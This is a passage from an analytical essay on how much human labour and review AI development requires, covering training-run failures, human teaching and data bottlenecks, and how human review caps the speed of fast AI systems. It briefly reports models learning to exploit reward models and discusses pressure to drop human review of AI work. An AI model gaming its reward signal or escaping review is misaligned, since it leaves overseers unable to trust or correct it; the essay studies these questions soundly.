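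People still changed the training data during the Llama run, adding more non-English text, mathematics and recent web pages and cutting back on material they had come to think was poor. Such decisions take skilled work but need not delay the run much, because training can continue while people make them.

Other developers have automated less. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) found that developers usually restarted interrupted jobs by hand, because their software could not restart them automatically. The developers of Salamandra, a family of models with up to 40 billion weights, also put each interrupted job back in the queue by hand. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) notes that a standard feature of the queueing software could have saved some of this work.

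On Solar Open, people carried out 17 of the 21 recoveries. The median interruption lasted 3.3 hours with manual recovery and 1.9 hours with automatic recovery. Lablup reports that automatic recovery succeeded in 33.3 per cent of cases and manual recovery in 12.5 per cent, but the automatic figure counts each chain of retries as one case. Only four of the 73 attempts in the 12 chains succeeded, or about one in 18. The software's advantage was that it retried about every 11 minutes, at any time of day.

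The newest figures come from Beam, whose main training took 21.9 days on 6,144 chips with a "goodput" of 77.0 per cent. Goodput usually means the share of time that goes into lasting progress, so the run lost the equivalent of about five days. Llama 3's figure was better, at 90 per cent, although the two developers may have measured it differently. Beam's reinforcement learning then took four weeks on about 10,500 chips. The model made more than 100 million attempts at tasks in that time, or about 40 a second, so people could have looked at only a tiny sample.

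### Why larger runs cannot wait for people

Failures become more frequent as a cluster grows. Lablup cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips would have one about every 30 minutes, and Llama 3's failure rate implies the same. At that rate, the 145-day run from the previous section would have nearly 7,000 failures. If people had to repair each one and took 3.3 hours, as they did on Solar Open, the next failure would come long before the repair was done, and the run would never finish.

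If people handled only the share of failures that they handled on Llama 3, they would make about 50 repairs. At 3.3 hours each, these would add a week to the 145 days of training. Spreading the same computation over 720,000 chips would cut the training to 20 days, but the chips would run for the same total number of hours and so have roughly the same number of failures. The repairs would still add a week, making the run a third longer. This week is part of W in the formula from the first section.

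Even automatic recovery can take too long. *PHOENIX* (2026) cites a report that clusters of around 100,000 chips fail about every 18 minutes, and that each failure stalls the entire job for about 10 minutes. Developers commonly save a checkpoint every 33 minutes, so after each failure the chips also repeat nearly 17 minutes of work on average. By the paper's approximation, useful training would fill only about 40 per cent of the time. Saving ten times as often would raise this to about 60 per cent if saving took no time. To do much better, the healthy machines have to keep working while the software replaces the broken one, as *PHOENIX* proposes.

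Many failures don't require anyone to touch the hardware. *Leto* (2026) cites a study of 19 large jobs at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, in which restarting on the same machines fixed 22.7 per cent of failures. In a study of a 256-chip cluster, the figure was 73 per cent. When a machine breaks, a spare can replace it. The Solar Open cluster kept three servers in reserve for this. A technician still has to repair the broken machine, but training can resume before the repair is done unless the spares have run out.

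All this experience comes from neural networks that engineers know well. The first full training run of a completely new algorithm would probably be more like OPT's than Llama 3's. The tools for restarting machines should carry over, but nobody would yet know which settings keep the learning stable or what to do when it goes wrong.

### The labour behind a run

The OPT paper has 19 authors, while Llama 3's contributor list has more than 500 names. Most of the extra people did work other than monitoring a bigger run. Llama 3 covered several model sizes, much longer texts and six rounds of further training after the main run, and each round needed new material.

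Contributor lists are a crude measure of labour. Someone who helped for a week is listed the same way as someone who worked for two years, and the lists omit most of the people who designed the chips, built the data centres or wrote the shared software. They also tend to omit paid annotators, whose work belongs to the question of how much people have to teach the system.

A rough calculation can still show how the work divides between preparing the run and watching it. Suppose that 500 contributors each spent six months on Llama 3, which makes 250 worker-years. If five engineers at a time watched the run around the clock for the 54 days, in eight-hour shifts, they would have worked 810 shifts, or about 3.5 worker-years. Preparation would then have taken about 70 times as much work as watching the run. Both inputs are guesses, but preparation would still have taken far more work if either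 were wrong by a factor of five.

The 250 worker-years are a twelfth of what Turing thought it would take to program a mind by hand. A second model that differed from the first only in its size or training text could reuse the software, most of the data and the repair tools, so it might need only a small fraction of the original labour. A model with a new learning algorithm would need much of the work done again, and Byrnes's three to six years would apply in that case.

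### How much of the work AI does

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervise the work that Claude leads. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures.

A rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months is very fast, even if the ratings are generous. If Claude's share needed no human time and was typical of the rest, Anthropic could do the same research with about three-quarters of the labour. But supervising Claude takes time, and the figure doesn't show whether Claude leads the parts that used to take people longest.

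OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This too is the company's own measurement. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. Help Net Security, a technology news site, reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had still needed human intervention.

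Outside researchers have tested whether agents can do the less well-defined part. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A run on one of the papers with another company's model had a similar outcome.

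Two papers are a very small sample, the original authors may have preferred their own approach, and stronger models have come out since. But the result fits what happened with training runs, where people automated the repairs first. A repair is simple to test because training either resumes or it doesn't, but research results have no such test, so someone with good judgement still has to decide whether they are right and were worth finding out.

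## How much teaching by people the system needs

The contributor lists in the previous section leave out most of the people who teach a model, such as the lawyers who grade its legal answers and the bankers who show it how to build a spreadsheet. Most of this teaching can happen before training starts, so it adds to the labour of building an AGI without necessarily adding to W, the time training spends tied to the outside world.

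### What the teachers do

A language model first learns from text that people wrote for other readers. In this stage, called pre-training, it predicts the next token of a passage, and the computer adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next token more likely. Nobody has to grade the predictions because the text contains the answers. If the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3.1 405B were all English prose, someone writing 1,000 words an hour in a full-time job would need about six million years to write them, though people had finished that writing before the training began.

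In a demonstration, a person writes the answer a good assistant would give, or records each step of a task, and the model learns to predict it. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and trained the model on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. If each demonstration took twenty minutes, the full set took a little over two worker-years. So few were enough because the model had already learned most of what it needed from text, and the demonstrations mainly taught it how to respond to a request.

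A stronger model can often do the teaching instead of people. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its model R1. This doesn't help the developer of the strongest model, who has no better model to copy.

Preference ratings use the fact that people can often recognise a good answer more easily than they can write one. InstructGPT's raters ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The developers then trained a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts the raters' choices:

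probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

A lead of one point means raters should prefer A 73 per cent of the time, and a lead of two points means 88 per cent. Once trained, the reward model can score millions of answers that no person sees. In an early experiment by Christiano and colleagues (2017), a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour to make. Another language model can also rate answers. In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), people wrote a list of principles and a model used them to choose the less harmful of two answers.

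In a training environment, people write the test and a computer grades the attempts. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* describes how a data company might teach a model to make good slides. The company builds a working copy of PowerPoint for the model to practise in, and hires consultants or designers to write a rubric for scoring the slides. For programming, companies buy the history of real software projects. They give the model the code from before an engineer fixed a bug, and test whether the model can fix the bug.

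An environment takes skilled work to build, but the model can then use it as many times as the chips allow. Beam made more than 100 million attempts at its tasks. At one minute each, grading them by hand would have taken about 900 worker-years.

### AlphaGo Zero and R1-Zero

The first AlphaGo learned to predict human moves from about 160,000 games by strong amateurs before it played against itself. In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), Silver and colleagues at DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero without human games. It started with random moves and knew only the rules.

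Before each move, AlphaGo Zero used its network to run a search of 1,600 simulations through possible continuations. The search usually found a better move than the network would have chosen without searching. The program then trained the network to choose that move directly and to predict who would win. The improved network made the next search better too, so the program could keep producing training examples slightly better than the network's own play.

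After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat that version 100–0. Playing those games one after another, at an hour each, would take about 560 years. Silver and colleagues also trained a similar network on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-taught network beat it after only a day of training. In Go, then, learning from human games sped up progress at first but eventually limited how well the program played.

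Language models start from a different position, because a program that began with random tokens would almost never produce a correct proof. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which the company described in January 2025, therefore began with a model that had already trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek then gave it mathematics and programming problems without any worked solutions. For each problem the model wrote a group of answers, and simple rules checked the final result or ran the code against tests. Each answer's reward depended on how it compared with the rest of its group:

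advantage = (score − group average) / spread of the group's scores

Suppose four of 16 answers to a problem are right, and each right answer scores 1 and each wrong one 0. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right answer +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the right answers more likely. If all 16 answers are right or all 16 are wrong, the scores are identical and there is nothing to learn from them, so the problems have to be hard enough to produce some wrong answers and easy enough to produce some right ones.

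On AIME 2024, a demanding American school mathematics competition, R1-Zero's success rate on a single attempt rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. The model also began to write longer reasoning and go back over its mistakes, although nobody had shown it how. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. DeepSeek trained the finished model, R1, on thousands of worked examples before the reinforcement learning, partly to make its reasoning readable.

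R1-Zero therefore learned more from people than AlphaGo Zero did. Its base model was trained on text containing a great deal of human mathematics, presumably including many worked solutions. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but when given hundreds of attempts, the original models solved at least as many problems. This suggests that the training mostly made the models more likely to use methods they already had. The result comes from fairly short training runs, and longer ones might produce new methods, as self-play did in Go.

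### When a computer can't check the answer

Practice works best when the score stays correct however hard the model is trained to raise it. The rules of Go and a proof checker come close to providing such a score. A reward model only approximates human raters' judgments, so training also reinforces bad answers that it scores too highly. DeepSeek avoided reward models for R1-Zero because it had found that the model learned to exploit them.

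Harder tasks make this much worse. Suppose a scorer accepts every good answer and wrongly accepts 1 per cent of the bad ones. If the model gets one answer in ten right, about 8 per cent of the rewarded answers are bad, but if it gets only one in a thousand right, about 91 per cent are bad. A scorer good enough for ordinary tasks can therefore be nearly useless on hard ones, where the model has most to learn.

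Rubrics help by dividing a vague judgement into smaller ones. For HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of medical advice, 262 physicians helped write 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, about ten each. A model can then check whether an answer told the patient to call an ambulance, which is easier than judging whether the advice was good. But the physicians have to know in advance what a good answer would contain, and a new kind of case needs new criteria.

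Skills from subjects with reliable scores could in principle carry over to subjects without them. Chetan Rane, who leads work on training environments at the data company Scale AI, says that some generalisation happens but that there are "fundamental limitations" (quoted in Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). His company sells training for specific tasks and so benefits if this is true, but limited generalisation would also explain why developers keep buying that training.

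### Models that write their own tasks

*Absolute Zero* (2025) had a model write its own training problems, so people didn't have to supply them, and a computer graded the answers. The model writes a short program and an input, and the computer runs the program to find the output. The model then has to predict the output, find an input that would produce it, or reconstruct the program from examples. Its reward for writing a problem is highest when its own attempts to solve it usually fail but sometimes succeed, and zero when they always fail or always succeed.

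A model with 7 billion weights that began training with one trivial program slightly outperformed similar models trained on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people. But its starting weights came from training on human text and code, and people chose the types of task.

In *R-Zero* (2025), one copy of a model writes mathematics problems and another solves them. The solver's most common answer counts as correct, and no program checks it. The models improved for a few rounds, but as the problems got harder, the share of these answers that were actually correct fell from 79 to 63 per cent.

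Later systems connect the invented tasks to something outside the model. In work that Meta researchers published in December 2025, an agent inserts bugs into real software projects and learns to repair them, using tests to check the repairs. The trained agent fixed real bugs better than one trained on problems written by people. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), a model writes questions for a search agent, which looks up the answers. The search agent matched or beat agents trained on questions written by people.

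These results make it plausible that models can take over much of the work of writing practice problems when a computer can check the answers. They are weaker evidence about tasks such as advising a client, where success is hard to define.

### What developers pay for

Developers still pay people. According to Kantrowitz, reinforcement learning made up more than half of Scale AI's training work in February 2026, up from less than a quarter six months earlier, and each task needs a specialised environment. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year.

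The most detailed figures are for Mercor, a company that recruits experts to teach and grade models. According to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, Mercor had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026. About 91 per cent came from model developers, and about two-thirds of revenue went to the contractors. By June, revenue had reached a rate of $2 billion a year. The growth figures are less reliable, because the summary reports that revenue was 70 per cent higher than in the first half of 2025 and also higher than in all of 2025. Both could be true only if revenue fell sharply in the second half of 2025.

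Two-thirds of $614 million is about $410 million, which at $100 an hour would pay for 4.1 million hours of work, or about 2,200 worker-years. In six months, one company may have supplied nearly three-quarters of the labour that Turing thought it would take to program a mind by hand. The true amount could easily be double or half that, because pay varies so much. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports an offer of $400 an hour to civil rights lawyers. Some of the work also went into testing finished models.

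Thousands of people share this work. Minfin's *Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Business Insider article, reports that Mercor had more than 30,000 contractors in February and paid them over $1.5 million a day. That averages about $50 each per day, so most of them must have worked a few hours a week at most. The 2,200 worker-years spread among 30,000 people come to about 17 working days each.

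Computing costs far more than teaching. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the same six months, more than ten times what Mercor received from all the model developers together. Josh You reports in Epoch AI's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent a total of nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. Mercor's competitors include Surge AI, whose reported revenue is around a billion dollars, and ChinaTalk estimates that American data companies make about half a billion dollars in sales to Chinese developers. But these companies' revenue also includes profit, less skilled work and sales to other customers, so adding it up would overstate how much expert teaching goes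 into the best models.

Foody (2026), Mercor's chief executive, argues in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that demand for specialised knowledge will grow as models become more capable. He had a financial interest in this claim, which he made while announcing that investors had put $750 million into the company. According to 茄子, Mercor forecasts that model developers will provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, and other businesses the rest. This suggests that the company expects much of the future teaching to be about particular workplaces.

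### Does all this teaching mean AGI is far away?

Dwarkesh Patel argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that if models will soon learn on the job as people do, there is no point in building each skill into them beforehand, just as people don't have to practise every program they might ever use before they start work. If models won't soon be able to learn on the job, he argues, AGI is not imminent.

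Patel describes a dinner with a biologist whose work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher there said it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel answers that each laboratory prepares its slides differently and that jobs are full of such small tasks. Building a training process for each one would not be worthwhile, whereas a new employee needs only an explanation and some practice.

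In an earlier essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he compared today's models to a series of saxophone students. Each student plays once, makes a mistake and leaves, and the next has only written notes on what went wrong. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn a white-collar job as easily as a person does.

Patel doubts that developers could build in only the skills of an AI researcher and leave automated researchers to find a better way to learn. He finds it very implausible that systems without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that people have worked on for most of a century. He also notes that developers pay to teach models to make a consultant's slides, which an AI researcher doesn't need to do. He takes this as a sign that developers don't expect their models to learn such skills for themselves soon.

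This spending is good evidence that today's models don't learn as people do, but weak evidence about how soon they will. A developer that expects a human-like learner in three years still wants something to sell until then. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, more than 26 times Mercor's, so the teaching could pay for itself even if it became useless within a year or two.

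Teaching a common skill once may also be cheaper, even if the system could learn it on the job. If a training environment costs $500,000 and saves a million users ten minutes of explanation each, it saves about 167,000 hours, at a cost of $3 for each hour saved. An environment at the same price that teaches the slide-reading habits of one laboratory with five users saves less than an hour. Patel accepts the argument for browsers and other common tools, but he thinks people underrate how much of most jobs is specific to one company.

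The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied to Patel in a comment on the earlier essay. He thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, much as in reinforcement learning. Current models judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each attempt, but he regards both as differences of degree, and models are improving at both. Until they catch up, developers can compensate with more training environments, more computation and experience shared across all copies of a model. Greenblatt therefore expects AI to automate AI research before it learns as efficiently as the best people.

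He adds that a person's lifetime of thinking takes perhaps 3 × 10^23 FLOP, while developers would soon be doing training runs of 10^27 FLOP, or about 3,300 lifetimes. A system that learned as much as a person from the same data and computation would quickly become far more capable than anyone. So Patel may be right that a human-like learner would make most of today's teaching unnecessary, but AI could still automate much research before such a learner exists. The macrophage example is still a good reason to doubt that AI would automate most other jobs in the same way.

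### Davidson on data bottlenecks

In *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, considers how a shortage of data would affect a software intelligence explosion. He divides progress into three phases. AI first matches people at AI research, then improves rapidly inside the data centre, and finally learns the other jobs in the economy.

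One objection is that an AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which would take years or decades to collect. Davidson agrees that today's methods would need that many. But he expects AI researchers to discover a learning algorithm at least as sample-efficient as a person during the intelligence explosion. A thousand people in each job could then wear cameras and record their screens for four months, which would provide more than 300 years of experience per job.

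How much teaching the system needs depends on how efficiently the new algorithm learns, though it wouldn't have to learn quite as efficiently as a person. Suppose a job takes a person ten years to master. A learner that needs 100 times as much experience would need 1,000 years of recordings, which 3,000 people could make in four months. A learner that needs 75,000 times as much, the ratio for language in an earlier section, would need 750,000 years of recordings, which would take 1,000 people 750 years to make.

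Davidson's main evidence is that human brains show such learning is possible, though they don't show how long it would take to find an efficient algorithm. He lists several routes to such learning, including better training methods, better learning from the context window, and practice material that AI generates from a small amount of real data. He is unsure how much the sample efficiency of training from scratch has improved so far, or whether it will ever match people's.

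Davidson argues that learning algorithms transfer well to new tasks, even though trained networks transfer badly, so an algorithm found on computer tasks could also work in a hospital or a factory. For example, a network that has learned chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's method can train a network to play either. The Transformer, the network design behind language models, was first used for text and now also handles images and sound. These examples are convincing evidence that a method will work in a new field, but less convincing evidence that it will be efficient there, since Transformers have needed large amounts of data in each new field too.

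Companies might also refuse to share recordings of their work, because the data give them an advantage over competitors. Davidson thinks AI companies could pay them more than the advantage is worth, or train a separate model for each. But he gives an example in which a deal fails. Three firms that make bread, butter and cheese for sandwiches earn $1 each. If all three sell their data, the industry earns $9. If only two sell, it earns $5, and the third takes $4 of that because the others need it. A buyer would therefore have to offer each firm more than $4 to keep it from refusing while the other two sell, and three such offers would cost more than $9. He still guesses that in competitive industries AI would automate most work within a year of the explosion.

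Another objection is that AI has depended on exponential growth in training data, which can't continue. Davidson replies that better software gets the same ability from less data and computation, and that researchers can use the same data in many experiments. His reply assumes that past gains came from better algorithms and would continue without more data or larger training runs. He admits that much of the measured progress may have come from better data. He also admits that some improvements appear only in larger runs, which might halve the rate of progress and could plausibly stop the explosion from accelerating. He classifies this as a shortage of computation, but that doesn't make it less serious.

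AI will also eventually exhaust human experts as a source of high-quality data. Today developers can improve a model's training by hiring someone better than the model. Once no such person exists, AI will have to make better examples itself. Davidson thinks it can do this by thinking longer about a problem than it normally would and then training on the result, as AlphaGo Zero did with its search. He thinks it can also write problems that are easier to check than to solve. He expects progress to be slower without human experts, but by the same factor at every step. If two successive steps would have taken four months and one month, they might take six months and a month and a half, so progress would still accelerate.

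The equal handicap is an assumption, and the handicap would be larger for later steps if checking gets harder as the work moves further beyond what people understand. With a handicap of 1.5 on the first step and seven on the second, the steps would take six and seven months respectively, so progress would slow down. Davidson's best evidence against a large effect is that data in many areas are already close to the level of human experts, yet software progress in those areas has plausibly not slowed.

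Davidson calls his last obstacle the "paradigm tax". AI will learn to do AI research from millions of articles, tutorials and programs people have written about today's methods. When it invents a new method, nobody will have written about it. A few technical papers won't be enough for a system that needs to see an idea in many contexts, so AI that had matched human researchers could fall behind them again. It could write the missing tutorials itself, which would take time and computation, though he concedes that models often learn less well from such text than from human writing. He expects learning methods to improve until new ideas no longer cause this problem.

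One reader of the essay doubted that the explosion could start accelerating before AI could learn roughly as efficiently as people, because research judgement has to keep up with changing methods. This is the most serious difficulty for Davidson's case. He relies on the explosion to find the efficient algorithm, but the explosion may need such an algorithm to keep going. He answers that AI could compensate with many fast copies and extensive testing, much as Greenblatt expects. That may work, depending on how much of research can be tested quickly.

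Davidson would be surprised if these obstacles made the explosion take more than twice as long. He is less confident about the period before it starts, and accepts that a lack of data might significantly delay automating AI research. Computer code is plentiful, but there are few records of good research judgement, such as how someone chose which experiment to run. If training on some research tasks doesn't carry over well to others, developers may have to record their researchers' screens or build training environments for most parts of the job.

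AI companies are at least well placed to do this, because their own researchers are on site and have less reason than a competitor to refuse. A thousand of them could record 300 years of research in four months. The recordings would show which experiments the researchers chose, but in many cases it would take months or years to find out whether they had chosen well.

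## What happens to human review when the system speeds up

AI systems can do much of the engineering in a research project, but they may still have to wait for a person to decide whether the results are right. Suppose a reviewer needs ten minutes to check each eight-hour day of work. When a human engineer does the work, the review takes about 2 per cent of the total time. An AI system working 100 times as fast does the same work in 4.8 minutes, so the review takes about twice as long as the work.

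### The cost of a ten-minute review

If the system stops for each review, its overall speed factor is the 480 minutes of work divided by the time that the work and the review now take:

overall factor = 480 / (480/s + 10)

This is W + C/s from the first section, applied to one day's work at a time.

| Speed factor (s) | Work | Review | Overall factor | Share of time spent on review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
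| 1 | 480 min | 10 min | 0.98 | 2% |
| 10 | 48 min | 10 min | 8.3 | 17% |
| 100 | 4.8 min | 10 min | 32 | 68% |
| 1,000 | 29 s | 10 min | 46 | 95% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 10 min | 48 | 100% |

The overall factor can never pass 48. A tenfold increase in speed from 100 to 1,000 raises it by less than half.

The owner also loses more work during the same ten minutes as the system gets faster. A system running 100 times faster could have done nearly 17 hours of work while it waited, and one running 1,000 times faster could have done about 167 hours, or 21 working days.

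If a day of work takes ten minutes to review, one reviewer can approve at most 48 days of work in an eight-hour shift, whether it comes from one fast system or many slow ones. Reviewing weekly instead of daily doesn't help, because five days of work would take fifty minutes to read. Hiring more reviewers lets more copies of the system run, but each copy still waits ten minutes for every day of work.

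The system could also carry on while people review what it has finished. Suppose one day's work in ten turns out to be faulty, and the system then has to discard everything it did during that review and start the day again. At a factor of 100, ten attempts take 48 minutes and the one failure wastes another ten minutes, so nine days of good work take 58 minutes. The overall factor is about 75, compared with 29 if the system waited for every review. This needs up to three reviewers at a time, and it works only if the system can undo its mistakes, as it can with a draft but not with a message it has sent to a customer.

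### Two opposite conclusions

Some people conclude that required human review will keep AI development near human pace, while others expect developers to be pressured to drop or automate it. The two groups make different assumptions about what the review is for.

Reviews would have to take much longer than ten minutes to keep development near human pace. Limiting the overall speedup to a factor of two would require four hours of review for every eight-hour day of work. That is plausible for research in which the reviewer has to repeat an experiment, but it seems high for a program that comes with good tests. The conclusion also assumes that the system needs the review to work. If a system can't tell which of its results are right and builds on the wrong ones, its developer has no reason to drop the review, because the system would only reach wrong answers sooner.

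The prediction that developers will drop or automate review depends on the assumptions that the system would work about as well without review and that people review its work mainly so they can trust it. At human speed, dropping a ten-minute review would save a developer 2 per cent of the time. At 100 times human speed, it would triple the pace of work, and at 1,000 times, it would multiply the pace by 22. A developer who kept the review could fall far behind one who didn't, unless customers or the law required both to keep it.

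In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) writes that one author can now generate more plausible-looking academic papers in a weekend than a committee can read in a whole reviewing cycle. Because AI writes faster than people can read, he expects that it will eventually both write and review the papers. He proposes that human reviewers mostly ignore the writing, since good prose no longer shows that an author has done careful work. This would save reviewers some effort, but they would still have to judge the research itself.

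Most reviews help the system work and also help people trust it, so whether to keep one depends on how often it catches something. Suppose each review takes ten minutes and one in twenty finds a mistake. At human speed, the reviews save time if a missed mistake would take more than 3 hours and 20 minutes to repair later. If the system works 100 times faster, each review holds up 1,000 minutes of its work, so a missed mistake would have to take the system more than 333 hours to repair, or about 42 working days. A developer who counts only lost work would drop many reviews that were worthwhile at human speed. But if a mistake destroys a customer's records, the customer loses just as much whether the system was fast or slow, and a fast system can make more such mistakes in a day.

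### A company that doubled its output

One mid-sized software company has already had to deal with faster work and limited review. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review, and merging adds the changes to the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

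The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer began using it, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed. Their main estimate is a gain of 1.46 times. This is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at only 14 and 18 per cent, and neither result was statistically significant.

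Developers don't seem to have met the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. But the total number of pull requests reached 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The company made up the difference mostly with software:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
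|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

On these figures, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The number with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, close to the growth in the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer approved roughly twice as many pull requests without comment as before but still commented on about three a month, so careful human review grew mainly because more people did it.

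The careful reviews didn't get faster either. Before the increase, the slowest tenth of pull requests that received a written human comment took more than about 63 hours from first change to merging. That threshold peaked at 114 hours in 2025 and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall times recovered because fewer changes went through careful review.

The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent, which He and colleagues call essentially flat, although the unmerged share rose from 9 to 15 per cent. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly. These results are decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but they don't show that the missing human reviews were useless. The AI reviewers may have caught the same faults, and some faults take more than a few months to appear. The merge rate is an especially weak measure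 here because the company had changed who decided what to merge.

This was also an unusually favourable case, because the company set no limit on spending for AI tools and had many new projects. Adoption raised output by 44 per cent in new projects and by a statistically uncertain 12 per cent in older ones. Still, output per developer had only doubled when most review moved to software. Evidently, pressure to automate review can arise without a machine that works a hundred times faster than a person.

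### From more code to more releases

Much of the gain developers get from AI disappears before they release a program. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier and compared how their output changed.

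The main measure of coding activity was commits, which are saved sets of related changes. AI tools together raised commits by as much as 180 per cent. The number of projects developers worked on rose by 50 per cent, and the number of releases, or versions packaged for people to use, by only 30 per cent.

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which software passes through six stages, from lines of code to releases. Each stage combines the output of the one before with further effort, such as review, coordination and design. They fitted the model to the effects of autocomplete, an early kind of tool that only suggests code as a developer types. If G is the number of times output has grown at one stage, the fitted model gives the growth at the next stage as

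(0.75 × G^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The formula assumes that people put the same effort into the later stages as before. As G grows without limit, the first term vanishes and the result approaches 1.59. Even an infinite supply of code would therefore raise output at the next stage by only 59 per cent, and each later stage would reduce the gain further:

| Stage | Measured gain from autocomplete | Gain by the formula | Gain by the formula with unlimited code |
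|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | Starting point | Unlimited |
| Files changed | 51% | 54% | 59% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 32% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 20% |
| Projects | 14% | 13% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 9% |

Going from about three times as much code to an unlimited amount makes almost no difference to the number of releases. This limit is steeper than the one in the ten-minute example because the work passes through several human stages instead of one. However, the model is very simple. Its close match with the measurements is weak support because Demirer and colleagues chose its two parameters to fit them.

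The limit also moves when AI takes over later stages. Agents working under a developer's supervision raised releases by 20 per cent, about twice what the formula allows for a tool that only writes code. Demirer and colleagues think these agents also help with commits and pull requests, and that the gap between code and releases may narrow as AI does more of the later work.

The comparison between 180 and 30 per cent is somewhat uneven. The figure for commits includes 34 points from agents that work alone, but the study doesn't estimate those agents' effect on releases. It also covers only public projects and can't measure code quality directly. Developers may put more improvements into each release without releasing more often, in which case the number of releases understates what they gained.

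There are human limits besides review. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months did not increase. Either many of the extra apps were poor or people had no time to find and try them, and faster programming wouldn't help much with either problem.

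### Raising an AGI like a child

Turing wanted to educate a machine to make it intelligent. A related proposal is to give an AGI a long, supervised childhood, in which people correct its behaviour as parents do, so that it acquires good values. This review would matter even if the system worked well without it, because a very capable system can still have bad values.

The usual objection is that a fast AGI would learn faster than people could teach it. Once it reached roughly a child's level, it could probably teach itself by reading, much faster than any adult could talk to it. Suppose a child gets two hours of an adult's attention every day for twenty years, or 14,600 hours in all. An AGI with a speed factor of 100 could get through the rest of its childhood in about 67 days. If it slowed down to human speed for the conversations, they would take another 20 months with teachers working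 around the clock, or seven years with one teacher at a time working forty-hour weeks.

So a supervised childhood could be much shorter than twenty years, but only if the developer ran the AGI at its teachers' pace at least nine-tenths of the time. If it kept running at full speed while a teacher went home for 16 hours, it would be more than two months older in subjective time when the teacher came back. The developer could pause it overnight, but competitors might not pause theirs.

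Byrnes considers a much closer form of supervision, in which people grade the AGI's thoughts. In his account of the brain, innate circuits send reward signals that shape what a person learns to want, and people would take the place of those circuits. He thinks this would fail because AGIs would think too fast and grading them would take too many people. At human speed, an AGI might have ten thoughts a second, each needing a grade. He expects brain-like AGIs to run 10 to 100 times faster than that, and expects there to be millions of them before long. If each grade took five seconds, one AGI running at 100 times human speed would keep 5,000 people constantly busy.

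The graders also couldn't understand the AGI's thoughts. Byrnes expects these to be patterns of activity in an enormous learned model of the world, full of concepts the AGI invented itself. He compares grading them to judging how the chess champion Magnus Carlsen is playing from a list of the connections in his brain.

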